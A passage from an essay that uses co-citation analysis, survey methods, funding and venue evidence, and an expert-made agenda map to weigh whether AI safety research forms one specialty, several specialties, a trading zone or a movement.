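The survey is good evidence that the clusters matched the field's intellectual history, but weaker evidence that the researchers formed a community. Small assumed that the field existed by asking about "collagen research", and the chapter then treats 11 complete replies as confirmation that it did. People can name the leading figures in a subject without belonging to a group that studies it. None of the four questions asked who had trained whom, who read whose drafts or who worked together. The chapter does describe a social change, from a small, cooperative field to a larger, more competitive one that attracted medical doctors, but this came from the literature and conversations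 with researchers.

Small's choice of whom to survey depended on the claim that the authors who cite a cluster are the specialty's current members. Sullivan, White and Barboni (1977) set out to evaluate this claim in *Co-Citation Analyses of Science*, using data on weak interactions, a specialty in particle physics. The claim is plausible for collagen, where the cited papers reported recent discoveries in a narrow subject, but plainly wrong for the thousands of biologists who cited Lowry.

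In *A cautionary view of co-citation analysis*, Hicks (1991) proposed seven basic questions for examining co-citation maps more critically, hoping to bridge the gap between "true believers" and "radical critics". How much the dispute matters depends on how people use the maps. Someone looking for active research fronts can accept a map that omits most papers. A government that divided its research budget by cluster would give nothing to a research community that had no cluster, and might fund a cluster that formed only because many papers cite the same popular tool.

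### Four hypotheses about AI safety

AI safety could be a single specialty, or a label that several machine learning specialties share. It could also be the trading zone between universities, companies and non-profits that Thieser and a co-author described, or a movement that funds and recruits people across specialties. Each hypothesis predicts different evidence.

| Hypothesis | Citations | Co-authorship | Text | Institutions |
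|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialty | work on different safety topics cites a common core and each other's results | teams overlap across topics | common terms with common meanings | its own venues, standards and training |
| Several specialties under one label | each topic mostly cites itself and its parent field | teams stay within topics | a common label, separate technical vocabularies | general machine learning venues and ordinary doctoral training |
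| Trading zone | results cross between types of employer | a few people with several affiliations connect the employers | a working vocabulary for joint projects, with different aims | exchanges of staff, money and computing power |
| Movement | recruits cite a few founding texts but otherwise their home fields | links between topics run through fellowships and funded projects | a common statement of purpose, with varied technical content | common funders, recruiters and forums |

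These hypotheses can overlap. For example, a movement might fund several specialties whose members also share results across employers. But the hypotheses differ on what holds the field together, and choosing between them using the mapping studies would require counts of the references between safety topics. The single large component in the network of 200 canonical papers is consistent with at least three of the hypotheses. Evidence from outside the networks therefore matters more here than it did for collagen.

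### Venues, training and money

In a study with data up to July 2025, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. AI ethics, by contrast, has FAccT and AIES. Some of the safety papers they studied came from workshops at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference. They also mention a new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but its name covers both fields.

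The lack of a dedicated conference is weak evidence against the hypothesis that AI safety is a single specialty. A young specialty may not have founded one yet, and AI safety researchers can discuss new work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong without waiting for a conference.

Fellowships such as MATS and PIBBSS fit two of the hypotheses. They may be training a specialty's next researchers, but a movement would also recruit from other disciplines, as PIBBSS does. If former fellows go on to use each other's results, the programmes are training a specialty. The movement hypothesis fits better if they return to separate literatures with a new sense of purpose. The fellowship data aren't yet enough to tell which is happening.

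Funders also help to define the field. *Methodology* lists a request for proposals from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, among other efforts to map AI safety research. When a funder publishes a list of topics and pays people to work on them, papers on those topics may come to look like a field because they share a funder.

However, the movement hypothesis can't explain most of the recent conference literature, which has no known connection to the dedicated safety organisations, fellowships or funders. The movement may have started work that other machine learning researchers then took up for their own reasons. Or much of this literature may have grown out of machine learning independently of the movement and been counted as safety afterwards.

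### A map drawn by experts

*Methodology* sorts technical AI safety work from December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 research agendas. The team collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them, and then checked and reclassified the results by hand. They also tried having an AI system revise the categories, working bottom-up from the papers, but said the results "weren't very good". This is a reason not to rely on automatic clusters alone, but it's hard to know how strong a reason, because the team reports no measure of how far the AI's categories differed from their own. Clusters based on wording could also differ from agendas based on aims without either being wrong.

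What makes something an agenda varies. The team list similar methods, similar aims, and "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They consider Anthropic's Circuits work on mechanistic interpretability very coherent, and it could be the core of a real specialty. At the other extreme is "iterative alignment", which they call enormous, leaderless and "unselfconscious". Their description sounds like a cluster whose researchers don't form a community.

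The agendas are too small to count as 70 specialties. The review includes about 700 links, or roughly ten per agenda, and the same people and work can appear under several agendas. The categories also change quickly. In 2024, the main division was between controlling AI systems and understanding them. A year later, it was between "black-box" work, which treats a model from the outside, and "white-box" work, which examines its internals. The team expect to revise the categories again.

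This map is more consistent with several specialties than with one. It leaves out policy, misuse and most other non-technical work, so it can't show whether governance researchers belong to the same group. The team asked ten friends to review the draft, then 50 technical researchers to quickly review the parts they knew best. These reviews will have caught errors, but they are a weaker test than Small's survey because the reviewers saw the map before giving their opinions.

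### Standards and boundaries

Members of a specialty usually share standards for what counts as a result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment research needs different standards from mainstream AI research because alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do certain things, even under pressure, and need to limit the worst case. Mainstream researchers instead show what a system can do and usually report its average performance. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time may do very well on a benchmark and still be unacceptable if the remaining 0.1% includes a catastrophe.

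These would be good reasons for a separate specialty, but Navaie is proposing standards, not describing ones that researchers already follow. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. (In a red-team study, people try to make a system fail.)

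If researchers rarely check each other's results, one of the ties that make a group a specialty is weak. But the pilot can't establish that such checks are rare. Navaie coded the papers alone, though a larger study with two coders is under way. A paper that reports a new result can seldom cite a replication of it, so later papers are a better place to look for checks. The pilot also has no comparison group, so ten papers from another part of machine learning might have scored just as low.

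Self-description is easier to find but harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disputes over who is doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. People who argue over a boundary evidently believe there is a group to belong to. But members of a movement would argue in the same way, perhaps more fiercely, so these disputes don't show that the group is a single specialty rather than a movement. The terms are also unsettled. Navaie uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI, including organisational practices and regulation, and "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping a capable system's goals compatible with human values.

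The view that AI safety is a single specialty has the least support. The technical literature is better described as several specialties under one label, while the idea of a movement better explains how the dedicated organisations recruit and fund people. The trading-zone hypothesis may correctly describe relations between employers, but it doesn't show whether their researchers work on common problems.

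Evidence from observing and interviewing researchers is still missing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the question of connecting the safety and ethics communities out of their study because it would need anthropological or sociological research. An improved version of Small's survey would be an inexpensive first step. An analyst could pick authors at random from work on robustness, interpretability, reward learning and governance, and first ask them to name their own field, without mentioning AI safety. Further questions would cover the field's main recent advances and leading researchers, who trained the respondents, and whose drafts they read. Members of one specialty should name many of the same people and results whatever their topic. If interpretability researchers name only other interpretability researchers, and robustness researchers name only other robustness researchers, then the label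 "AI safety" covers several specialties.
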